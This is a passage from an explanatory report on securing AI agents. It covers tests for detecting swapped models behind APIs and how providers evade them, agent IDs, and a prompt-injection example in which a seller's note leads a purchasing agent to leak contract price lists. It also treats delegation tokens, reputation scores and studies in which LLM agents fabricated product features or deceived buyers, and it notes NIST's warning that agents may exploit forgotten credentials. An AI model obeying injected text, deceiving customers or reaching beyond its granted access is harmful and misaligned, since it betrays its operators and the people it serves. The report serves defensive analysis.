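D = (average similarity within the API's responses) + (average similarity within the reference responses) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

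If both sets of responses come from the same source, D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is larger than chance would explain, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups and counts how often they produce a D at least as large. With about 10 samples per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%. When Gao and colleagues applied it to commercial APIs for four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of 31 gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A watermark or another undisclosed change in how a provider serves the model could also cause a difference, so these results don't prove that the providers were dishonest.

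A provider can avoid detection in several ways. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but these were right only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Asking a model what it is also failed, because models rarely report their own size correctly and a hidden instruction can make one claim to be another. A provider can also mix the copy's responses with the real model's. When one response in five came from the quantized copy, the D test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

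Some sellers may substitute a different model without trying to hide it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without saying how they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models at three of them. They checked each of these 24 endpoints with LLMmap, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

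The method was fairly accurate on six endpoints that the team built, three of which served the model they advertised. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged a correct endpoint 3% of the time, while the D test missed about 19% of substitutions. But in four of the eleven mismatches, the detected model was larger or newer than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money has little reason to do that, so careless routing or errors in the method may explain some of the eleven. The team also chose the three services partly for their popularity and doesn't extend the result to the other 14.

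A correct match can also mislead. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced to save money. They also warn that passing the test during one period doesn't guarantee anything about later requests.

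The most sensitive of these tests is also the newest. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, set out to detect a provider that swaps the model for only a few requests, without accusing honest providers that merely use unusual settings. They run the advertised model themselves and calculate how surprising each response would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), H is the model's expected surprisal, and σ² is the variance. The sums run over all tokens in the response. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3. The team set the limit for this count by running the same procedure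 on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setup the limit was 7 out of 200. If a provider swaps the model for a tenth of the requests, about 20 responses come from the substitute, and roughly two in five of those must score above 3 for the test to detect the swap.

On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test detected a substitute answering 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. It always detected a substitute from DeepSeek, a different family of models. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. For short responses, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who served the old model. For long responses from the developer's own platform, it was at most 7%, even when the old model answered a quarter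 of 400 requests.

Mei and colleagues made these mixtures themselves from real responses, so no provider was trying to defeat the test. They cite work showing that a provider can fake a model's fingerprint. The test also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-5.

One provider in the experiment openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of those with long ones. Almost all agents have their own instructions, so the test would often flag an honest agent as a substitution. These tests can help Quickword's operator check its supplier, but they don't suit an outsider like the firm hiring Quickword, which sees only the finished translations.

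### IDs for AI systems

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, with any other information that a party relying on the ID may need attached. They define an instance roughly as one chat session, with one initial user and one history. The ID combines a label for the system with a label for the instance. The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, issues the ID and links it to documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created.

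The deployer also needs rules for when an ID changes. A new chat gets a new instance label, and a saved chat keeps its old one when the user reopens it. If a user continues a conversation in two directions from an earlier point, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. A new underlying model or further training changes the system label. These rules handle the first three hard cases well. The thousand copies would share a system label but each have their own instance label, and anyone who checked the system label would see the overnight replacement.

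The links between instances are most useful after something has gone wrong. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and it creates sub-agents at several deployers. Each sub-agent's ID points back to the original, so the police can trace the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this through internet addresses too, with more time and effort. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper, compares agent IDs to process IDs, the numbers an operating system gives running programs so that it can monitor or restrict one of them. The 2025 paper also suggests that counterparties could create demand for IDs by insisting on more information as agents take on more complex roles.

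A relying party has to know that the ID is unaltered, that the stated deployer issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Signatures and encrypted connections can largely establish this. The relying party also has to trust the deployer, a problem that Chan and colleagues set aside. A deployer that secretly replaces the model can leave the system label unchanged, and every signature will still verify. Honest deployers also make mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation from the original release.

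### Cost, privacy and evasion

People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue them IDs. If important services required IDs, these people would have to use a deployer or be locked out. Chan and colleagues reply that a free automated service could issue IDs, as Let's Encrypt does with certificates for websites. That would solve the problem of cost, but Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a web address. A similar service for agents couldn't easily check which model is running on someone's laptop.

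Privacy is a more serious objection. Even if an ID doesn't name the user, the times and details in an incident report may identify them, and a government or a thief could obtain the deployer's list of which account is behind each ID. Services could also compare the IDs they have seen to track an agent across the web, as advertisers track people with cookies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only the attributes it needs, and requiring IDs only where an agent can do serious damage, such as in large payments or contact with people. Most everyday use would then need no ID, but this would not protect a long-running personal assistant that makes payments for its owner every day.

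IDs are also easy to evade. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, which then gets a new ID with no link to the old one. A deployer could catch this by comparing everything a user types across chats, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such invasive checks for high-stakes uses. For other uses, they would let agents without an ID use services, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. Users can also lend an ID, and thieves can steal one and leave its owner to take the blame, so Chan and colleagues don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They expect people to hesitate before lending an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but this will only deter people who can't easily get another one.

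## Authenticated agents that are misled into misusing their authority

An attacker who can't steal an agent's key or borrow its ID can still try to get the agent to send the request itself. The agent then uses its own key on its own machine, so every identity check correctly identifies it. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses authority from one party to serve another.

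### Hardy's compiler

The name "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

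Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and entered it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hard-coding restrictions into the compiler would not solve the problem. If it blocked all writes to SYSX, it would also block users who are entitled to put files there. If it blocked only writes to BILL, someone would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written, and became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

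Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer gave it permission to write the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX. When the compiler opened a file, it couldn't specify which permission to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two permissions.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply another for the output file. A customer without access to BILL would have no capability to supply, and typing its name would achieve nothing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally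 different from systems that use permission lists.

### The purchasing agent as a deputy

The purchasing agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The firm has given it a small budget and access to a folder of supply contracts, and sellers send it text. Suppose the finished translation ends with a note saying that the seller needs the price lists from the firm's other contracts to certify its work. The seller can't open the folder itself, but if the agent's model treats the note as part of the job, the agent will fetch the price lists and send them. The file server allows the request because it comes from an authenticated agent with permission to read the folder.

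The purchasing agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's customer could enter a file name in only one field, while a seller can put a request anywhere in the text the agent reads. A programmer could also find the line in the compiler's code that opened the wrong file, but no line in the agent's code sends price lists to sellers, because the model chose that action at runtime.

### The argument and its premises

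The argument that authentication can't prevent this has three premises:

1. An agent's actions depend on the text it reads.
2. An attacker can write some of that text.
3. Authentication checks who sends a request, not why.

Therefore, a correctly authenticated request can serve the attacker.

The argument is incomplete because a seller's text might affect only something harmless, such as the name the agent gives a saved file. The conclusion follows only if the attacker's text can lead the agent to do something its operator wouldn't want, and the best objections are that it can't.

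As models become more resistant to prompt injection, the damage falls, but attackers can keep trying. If an injection hypothetically works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If developers make the model ten times more resistant, the chance falls to about 10%, but the attacker can raise it again by making more attempts. Attempts with identical text wouldn't be independent, but an attacker can vary the wording and may be able to practise on a copy of the same model.

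In its August post, NIST says that guardrails within the model can't yet fully solve the security problems of agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) starts from a stronger claim by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, that agents may always remain susceptible to injection. Someone may still build a fully resistant model, but an operator deciding today what an agent can access shouldn't count on having one.

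A second objection is that software can track where each piece of text came from and restrict what it can influence. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two designs from 2025 that do this. CaMeL derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone and confines the agent to that plan. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and integrity, and code outside the model enforces rules about where the labelled data may go. Under CaMeL, the purchasing agent's plan might be to send the contract, save the translation and pay $40, and a note in the translation could not add a step that opens other contracts.

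This works well for jobs that someone can plan in advance, but less well when the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. If the purchasing agent compares offers from three sellers, their text has to influence its choice, and one of them can win the job with a false claim of legal expertise. A label would correctly identify the seller as the source of the claim but wouldn't show whether the claim is true. Untrusted Content Masking, a 2026 method that hides untrusted parts of web pages from an agent, has a similar limit. Its scope excludes attacks in which trustworthy-looking data misleads the model without containing instructions.

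The operator could also try to keep attackers' text away from the agent. That might work for an agent that reads only the firm's own database, but the purchasing agent's job is to deal with strangers. The purchasing agent could save the translation without reading it, which would have blocked the request for price lists, but somebody else would then have to check the translation.

The premise about authentication is close to true by definition, and people who sell identity checks accept it. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometrics company, is particularly concerned about agents that have authenticated with a valid passkey without anyone verifying their specific intent. A service can use authorization to learn somewhat more about why an agent is making a request. PAuth, another design that Dantuluri and Sundi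 describe, ties authority to the task the user requested, so a server can check whether a value in a request came from that task or from an injection. A bank could then refuse a payment to an account number that first appeared in a seller's note.

The conclusion therefore holds for most agents that deal with strangers, although good design can reduce the number of actions it applies to.

### Treating the model as untrusted

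An operator who can't be sure that a model will resist an attack can design the system around it on the assumption that it won't. Dantuluri and Sundi make this their standard, assuming that an attacker controls the model's entire output. Under their standard, a well-governed system must still keep the agent within its delegated authority, prevent anyone from using a stolen credential elsewhere, and record who was responsible. They write, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." This is too strong, because a model that resists most attacks prevents most of the losses. They do accept that content filters are a useful addition.

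The assumption is useful even when there is no attacker. A file server that denies access to the price lists protects them whether the model was following a hidden instruction, had misunderstood the job or was taking a shortcut. Investigators, however, have to distinguish these causes. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed because an adversary directed them.

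External limits can fail too. NIST's August post warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The October practices tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit such weaknesses.

### A delegation chain, step by step

Suppose a manager at the firm logs in at 9:00 and authorises the purchasing agent to buy translations for the day. At 10:00 the purchasing agent hires the translation agent for contract 17, and the translation agent brings in a third agent to check the technical terms in an annex. Each agent gets its own token from the firm's server.

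| Holder | What the token permits | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Read all 200 contracts; spend up to $100 in total | 17:00 |
| Translation agent | Read contract 17 | 10:30 |
| Terminology agent | Read annex B of contract 17 | 10:15 |

The chain follows the rule of attenuation, under which each step can narrow authority but never widen it. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions that the three tokens permit, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ are their expiry times, then

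A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ and t₃ ≤ t₂ ≤ t₁

The firm's server could enforce this by approving every new token itself, but there is also a method that lets agents narrow their own tokens. It uses a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The server has a secret K and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, "read contracts")
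s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "contract 17 only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 10:30")

The translation agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When it asks for a file, the server repeats the calculation from K and checks that the result is s₂. The agent can't remove the time limit without s₁. It can add a restriction without contacting anyone by computing HMAC(s₂, "annex B only"). Macaroons, a token format from 2014, work this way.

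The method is harder to use when each token must also work only with its holder's key. If the translation agent's token contains the restriction "only with the translation agent's key", the terminology agent can't use any token made from it, because restrictions can be added but not removed. The translation agent therefore has to go back to the firm's server. It proves that it has its own key, names the terminology agent's key and asks for access to annex B until 10:15. The server checks that the original permission covers this request and issues a new token, which also records the chain back to the manager.

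Suppose contract 17 contains a hidden instruction to fetch contract 18. If the translation agent follows it, the file server rejects the request because the agent's token covers only contract 17. A stolen copy of the token would be useless without the agent's key, and the token expires at 10:30.

If the manager gets suspicious at 10:10, she can revoke the purchasing agent's token, and the server will reject the two tokens that depend on it. The delay depends on how often services check for revocations, so a file server that updates its list every five minutes could keep accepting a revoked token until 10:15. Revocation also can't undo the disclosure of a contract that an agent has already read.

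Hardy's problem can recur in this chain. The translation agent might ask the purchasing agent to fetch contract 18. If the purchasing agent uses its own token, the file server will grant the request. To prevent this, the purchasing agent has to send the request under the translation agent's token, which doesn't cover contract 18. Ordinary code has to choose the token, since an attacker who controls the purchasing agent's model would choose the stronger one.

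Attenuation also doesn't guarantee that a narrower grant is appropriate. A hijacked purchasing agent could give an attacker's agent access to all 200 contracts without breaking the rule, because the only limit on what the purchasing agent can pass on is the manager's original grant.

### *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi tested a system of this kind against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, injected text that leads an agent to exceed its task's permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than it needs. A sub-agent does part of a job that another agent delegates to it. They derived eight requirements from these threats and checked whether four widely used tools for building agents meet them by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none, and MCP met some through its July 2026 authorization rules.

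| Requirement | MCP's coverage |
|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | Partial |
| Delegation only narrows authority | None |
| A token works only for its holder | Partial |
| Credentials expire soon | Full |
| Keys change automatically | Partial or none |
| Revocation reaches services promptly | Partial or none |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Partial or none |
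| Code outside the model makes access decisions | Partial |

Three entries say "partial or none" because Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP differently in two places. The ratings come from reading the specification, so they don't show how well MCP works in practice. The specification's rules are also optional. In a survey cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

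Of the other three tools, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They note that none of the three is presented as an authorization system, so a developer who wants one has to add it. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic supports the finding for LangGraph. It found that LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit do not, by default, check the values in each request before carrying it out.

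Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. It issues a narrower token at each step of delegation, ties the token to the receiving agent's workload identity and checks every request without consulting a model. They compared it with a baseline in which one bearer token with broad permissions passes unchanged from agent to agent, and the model decides what it may do. All four attacks succeeded against the baseline and failed against the broker.

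They also measured how many actions an attacker could take through a compromised sub-agent. Their simulated environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something to use it on. Across 2,000 random scenarios, the sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 actions under the baseline and an average of 1.5 under the broker.

The size of this difference depends on the simulation's set-up, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. The baseline gives every sub-agent a token for everything, so a compromised one can always do everything. The 1.5 is the average size of the simulated tasks, and a real task might need hundreds of actions. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the fact that the broker's limit stays the same when the firm adds tools and files, while the baseline's risk grows.

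The test also counts all actions equally, even though one permitted action, such as sending an email, can do more damage than thousands of others. The compromised agent in the test was always a sub-agent, but an attacker who takes over the main agent gets everything the user granted it.

The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to remove restrictions and to use a child of a revoked token. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens that Dantuluri and Sundi sent it. This second test is weak evidence that the cryptography is secure, because guessing a valid signature is so unlikely, but it could have exposed a programming error. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to avoid such checks.

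One attack succeeded, in which the attacker presented both a stolen token and the victim's workload identity to the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this case as covered by their assumption that the system authenticates workload identities correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a test of the broker, but it leaves the broker exposed to every weakness in how agents prove who they are.

The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is also too broad. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that uses its authority in a way nobody intended, but the broker checks only whether the agent has that authority. In the price list example, the purchasing agent has permission to read the whole folder and to write to sellers, so the broker would allow both steps. It would stop the leak only if the manager had limited the agent to contract 17.

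Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also haven't connected the broker to any of the tools they examined or tried it with a live model. The experiment shows that a small program can enforce permissions correctly in a simulation, but not how often a real firm would set those permissions correctly.

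A broker also can't control actions that don't pass through it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents which operate a browser or a computer screen bypass the usual authorization controls on APIs. If the purchasing agent clicks "send" in the manager's open email account, it never asks the broker for permission.

### NIST's ten design tenets

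In October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for systems that give agents identities and permissions. According to the post, limits on an agent have to come from outside its model, and "guardrails alone are insufficient" (quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*).

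According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. The system should record the agent's actions in a log the agent can't alter. To stop a confused deputy, NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), separate policies and access decisions made by fixed rules.

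These principles overlap heavily with Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements. NIST didn't test them the way Dantuluri and Sundi tested their broker, but it drew on more than 600 responses to its February concept paper and has no product to sell.

NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Dantuluri and Sundi's review suggests that this is because none of the nine standards they examined covers all eight requirements, though some record who delegated what and others tie a token to its holder. They also found no standard way to combine these pieces so that each delegation produces a narrower, short-lived token that is tied to the next agent and enforced outside the model.

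In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Its August post lists two specifications directly relevant to delegation. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent ask for a detailed permission, such as one payment to one seller. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would pass a permission's limits along a chain of agents. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

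NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order told federal agencies to make this change in official communications. The project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is therefore now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In these documents, an "SI agent" is an ordinary AI agent, and the term doesn't imply greater intelligence than a person's.

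### Harm within the granted authority

Perfectly enforcing the tokens in the example would stop the translation agent from accessing the other 199 contracts, but the agent could still leak contract 17.

If an attacker takes over the purchasing agent, the firm can at least work out the most it could lose through spending, because the agent can't spend more than its $100 budget. A limit of $100 per job would be much weaker, because the attacker could make the agent start another job. Losses from leaked information have no comparable limit, since a single contract may be worth more to a competitor than the agent's budget for a year.

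Narrower permissions reduce both risks, but they make the agent less useful. A purchasing agent that can read only contract 17 can't see that contract 18 already includes a translation of the same clauses. When it needs something its token doesn't cover, it has to stop and ask for access. If that happens often, the manager will be tempted to grant access to the whole folder.

A series of permitted steps can also do harm that no single step reveals. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a directory, which looks harmless, and later deletes them. The purchasing agent's job includes both reading contracts and writing to sellers, which together are enough to leak a contract.

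Permissions do even less to prevent bad work. The translation agent could omit a clause on liability, or turn "the supplier may terminate" into "the supplier must terminate", without exceeding its permission to read files or spend money. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a cheap model chosen by its operator, or a mistake. The log would correctly record which agent delivered the translation and who hired it. To find the error, the firm would need someone who can read both languages.

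## Reputation scores and how far past conduct predicts future conduct

Permissions don't stop an agent from doing bad work or leaking data it is allowed to read, but reputation can help in two ways. A record of earlier jobs gives the firm evidence of how the agent usually behaves, and the threat of a bad record gives the agent's operator a reason to keep it behaving well. The benefits are separate, because the firm can use a record to identify an honest agent that makes many mistakes even if no threat would improve it, and an operator with no record yet may still want to earn a good one.

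### The beta score

Suppose Quickword does each job well with a fixed probability p, which nobody knows. Before the first job, the firm has no reason to favour any value of p between 0 and 1. After r good jobs and s bad ones, Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes each value of p plausible in proportion to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. The chance that the next job will be good is the average of p under these weights:

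score = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step uses the identity ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The weights form a beta distribution, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail used to build a reputation system in 2002. With 48 good jobs and 2 bad ones, the score is 49/52, or 0.94.

The beta score is more sensible for newcomers than a plain average. An agent with one good job has a perfect average but a beta score of 0.67, and an agent with no jobs starts at 0.5.

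The formula assumes that p is the same for every job and never changes, and that somebody correctly records each job as good or bad. Any of these assumptions can fail for AI agents.

Quickword may be better at web pages than at contracts, for example. Zhang and colleagues warn in their design for open agent networks that a single score across all topics lets an agent earn trust in one field and abuse it in another. A separate score for each kind of job would address this, but each score would be based on less evidence. If Quickword has translated 48 web pages and 2 contracts, all of them well, its overall score is 0.98 and its score for contracts alone is 0.75.

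A common compromise is to pull the contract score part of the way towards the overall score. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), which studies reputation kept separately for each skill, treats the strength of this pull as a security setting. A stronger pull makes better use of scarce evidence, but it lets an attacker use low-value jobs to qualify for valuable ones. Separate scores also don't help when two jobs need the same skill and only one is worth cheating on.

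### When a good record is worth more than a theft

Suppose Quickword's operator makes a profit of $2 on each job and, as long as customers are satisfied, each job has a 95% chance of leading to another. The expected profit from all future jobs is

2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.95³ + … = 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $38

If cheating on one job is certain to end the business, it pays only when the extra gain exceeds $38. In general, with a profit of π per job, a chance δ of another job and a gain g from cheating, a good record deters cheating when

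g < πδ / (1 − δ)

A supply contract that a rival would buy for $500 does not meet this condition. The operator's future work would be worth more than $500 only if customers paid enough to give it a profit of over $26 a job, or if the chance of another job rose above 99.6%. A low price is therefore a reason for caution, because an operator that earns almost nothing from honest work has little to lose by cheating.

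The calculation also assumes that customers always trace a leak to Quickword. If they trace only one in ten, the expected loss from cheating falls to $3.80. Customers are more likely to notice a clumsy translation than a leak, so the same record gives the operator a stronger reason to translate well than to keep secrets.

A deposit can reduce deception that ratings alone don't prevent. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, controlled all the buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. With ratings alone, sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system. They deceived buyers less when they could attach a warrant, a sum held in escrow that the seller loses if a buyer challenges the product and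 it is not as advertised.

The deposit would have to exceed $462 to deter the $500 leak if discovery were certain, and $4,962 if customers traced one leak in ten. Undetected cheating isn't a problem in the simulation because buyers learn the true quality after every purchase.

### Whether the agent or only its operator responds to the score

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides to cheat also loses the future profit. This is usually true for a human trader, but at Quickword the model picks the actions and the operator collects the money. A running instance may also shut down after translating one contract.

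*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to a falling score. Agents wrote product listings for a simulated market and could invent attractive features, such as "fully waterproof". Under competitive pressure, various models fabricated features at rates of 63% to 80% despite instructions to be honest. In the main experiment, buyer complaints lowered an agent's star rating, which reduced its sales.

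Explaining this rule in the prompt did not lead the models to correct themselves, but fabrication dropped sharply when ordinary code added a short note only after an agent's rating had fallen. The note reminded the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them. In a comparison group, the rating stayed high whatever the agent wrote, so the note never appeared and the agents kept fabricating. Yang and colleagues also tested a placebo note at the same moments, which ruled out the possibility that any extra prompt to reflect would have worked.

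The model doesn't keep any of the sales revenue, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they describe the resulting honesty as self-interest rather than compliance. It had a goal of winning customers and learned from the note that its conduct was hurting that goal. Operators decide whether to add such a note to encourage honesty, so one who plans to cheat can leave it out.

A bad score therefore puts pressure mainly on the operator, who can respond by changing the agent's instructions or model. This makes reputation useful against careless operators, but it does little against prompt injection, because an attacker who hijacks Quickword loses nothing when Quickword's score falls. The operator still has a reason to spend money protecting the agent, but only up to the $38 that its future is worth.

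### How much of the past to remember

After 100 good jobs, Quickword has a beta score of 0.99. If it then fails every job, its score stays above 0.8 until the 25th failure. Customers who rely on a threshold of 0.8 would keep sending it work until then.

The usual repair is to let old records fade. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a 2025 design for agent reputation, combines Bayesian updating with such a decay. Suppose every older record loses 10% of its weight with each new job. The 100 good jobs then have a combined weight of about 10, and the score develops as follows:

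| Jobs so far | Weight of good jobs | Weight of bad jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 failure | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 failures | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 |

Two failures are now enough to bring an agent's score below 0.8, but a long good record adds little to a score, because no agent can score above 0.92 and a newcomer reaches 0.91 after 22 good jobs. Giving older jobs less weight also helps bad agents. After its two failures, Quickword needs only three good jobs to get back above 0.8.

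A system can prevent such quick recoveries by raising trust slowly and cutting it sharply after a confirmed violation, as *DynaTrust* (2026) does to defend against agents that turn hostile after a period of good conduct. This suits clear-cut offences, but language models also make ordinary mistakes at random, and sharp cuts for those punish honest agents too. They also make a false accusation an easy way to ruin a competitor.

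An agent that cheats rarely keeps a high score whether memory is long or short. If Quickword leaks one contract in every 20 and customers notice each time, its score settles near 0.95 with full memory and never falls below 0.82 with the 10% decay.

Forgetting is most useful when an agent changes without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose Quickword's operator switches to a cheaper model that fails on 30% of jobs. The 100 good jobs were done by a different system, but with full memory the score would take about 195 more jobs, including around 58 failures, to fall below 0.8. With the 10% decay, it would take about six jobs. A stricter rule would start a new record whenever the model changes, but an operator who improved its model would then lose its reputation, which would give it a reason to hide the change.

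### Good conduct followed by betrayal

Forgetting can limit only what happens after the first betrayal. An attacker who needs to steal only one contract can behave perfectly until it arrives. This preparation need not cost anything, because Quickword's operator would earn $200 from the 100 honest jobs that built the record.

Even an operator that never planned to cheat may start once it decides to close the business, because it will get no more jobs and so has no future profit to lose. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. This is consistent with sellers cheating because they plan to leave, but some may have left because their business was already failing, which would also produce bad feedback.

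The XZ Utils backdoor was a real attack that followed a long record of good conduct. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained the tool alone and had little time. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to accept more help, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions.

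In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a hidden backdoor. It let anyone with a particular private key run commands on affected machines through the SSH login program. A few weeks later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. By then the new version had reached some test and fast-moving editions of Linux, but few production servers.

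A better scoring formula would not have prevented the xz backdoor. Jia Tan's earlier improvements were mostly real work, so a high score would have summarised the record accurately. The threat of losing that score would have done little to deter the attack, because access to many servers was worth far more than anything an unpaid volunteer could lose. The good record also increased the possible damage, because Lasse Collin, the maintainer, would not have let a newcomer publish releases.

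Limiting what a good record allows someone to do would have been more useful. Part of the malicious code was in the package that Jia Tan released but not in the project's public source code. A routine check that rebuilt each package from the public code and compared it with the released version would have exposed the difference, however much anyone trusted the maintainer. The firm could similarly refuse to send its most sensitive contracts to any outside agent, even one with a perfect score.

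### The sale of a good name

An operator can sell its record to somebody who will betray its customers, instead of betraying them itself. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modelled such sales on the assumption that customers can't see when a business changes hands. He showed that good names can't end up only with good firms. If they did, customers would pay firms with good names so much that bad firms would want to buy good names too.

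Quickword's name is worth about $38 to an honest buyer who expects the same stream of jobs. A buyer who plans to steal a $500 contract could pay about $380 for it and still make a profit, so the highest bidder may well be the most dangerous one.

However, the possibility of a sale can also improve conduct. An operator about to retire has no future jobs to lose, but if it can sell its name, cheating would destroy the name's sale value. Banning sales would remove this incentive, and a ban is hard to enforce when customers see only a key. Disclosing sales would be better. If a registry rechecked who controls each agent and marked any change, customers could give less weight to the earlier record. The seller would get a lower price, but a careful customer would no longer mistake the buyer for the seller.

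### When customers see only part of what happens

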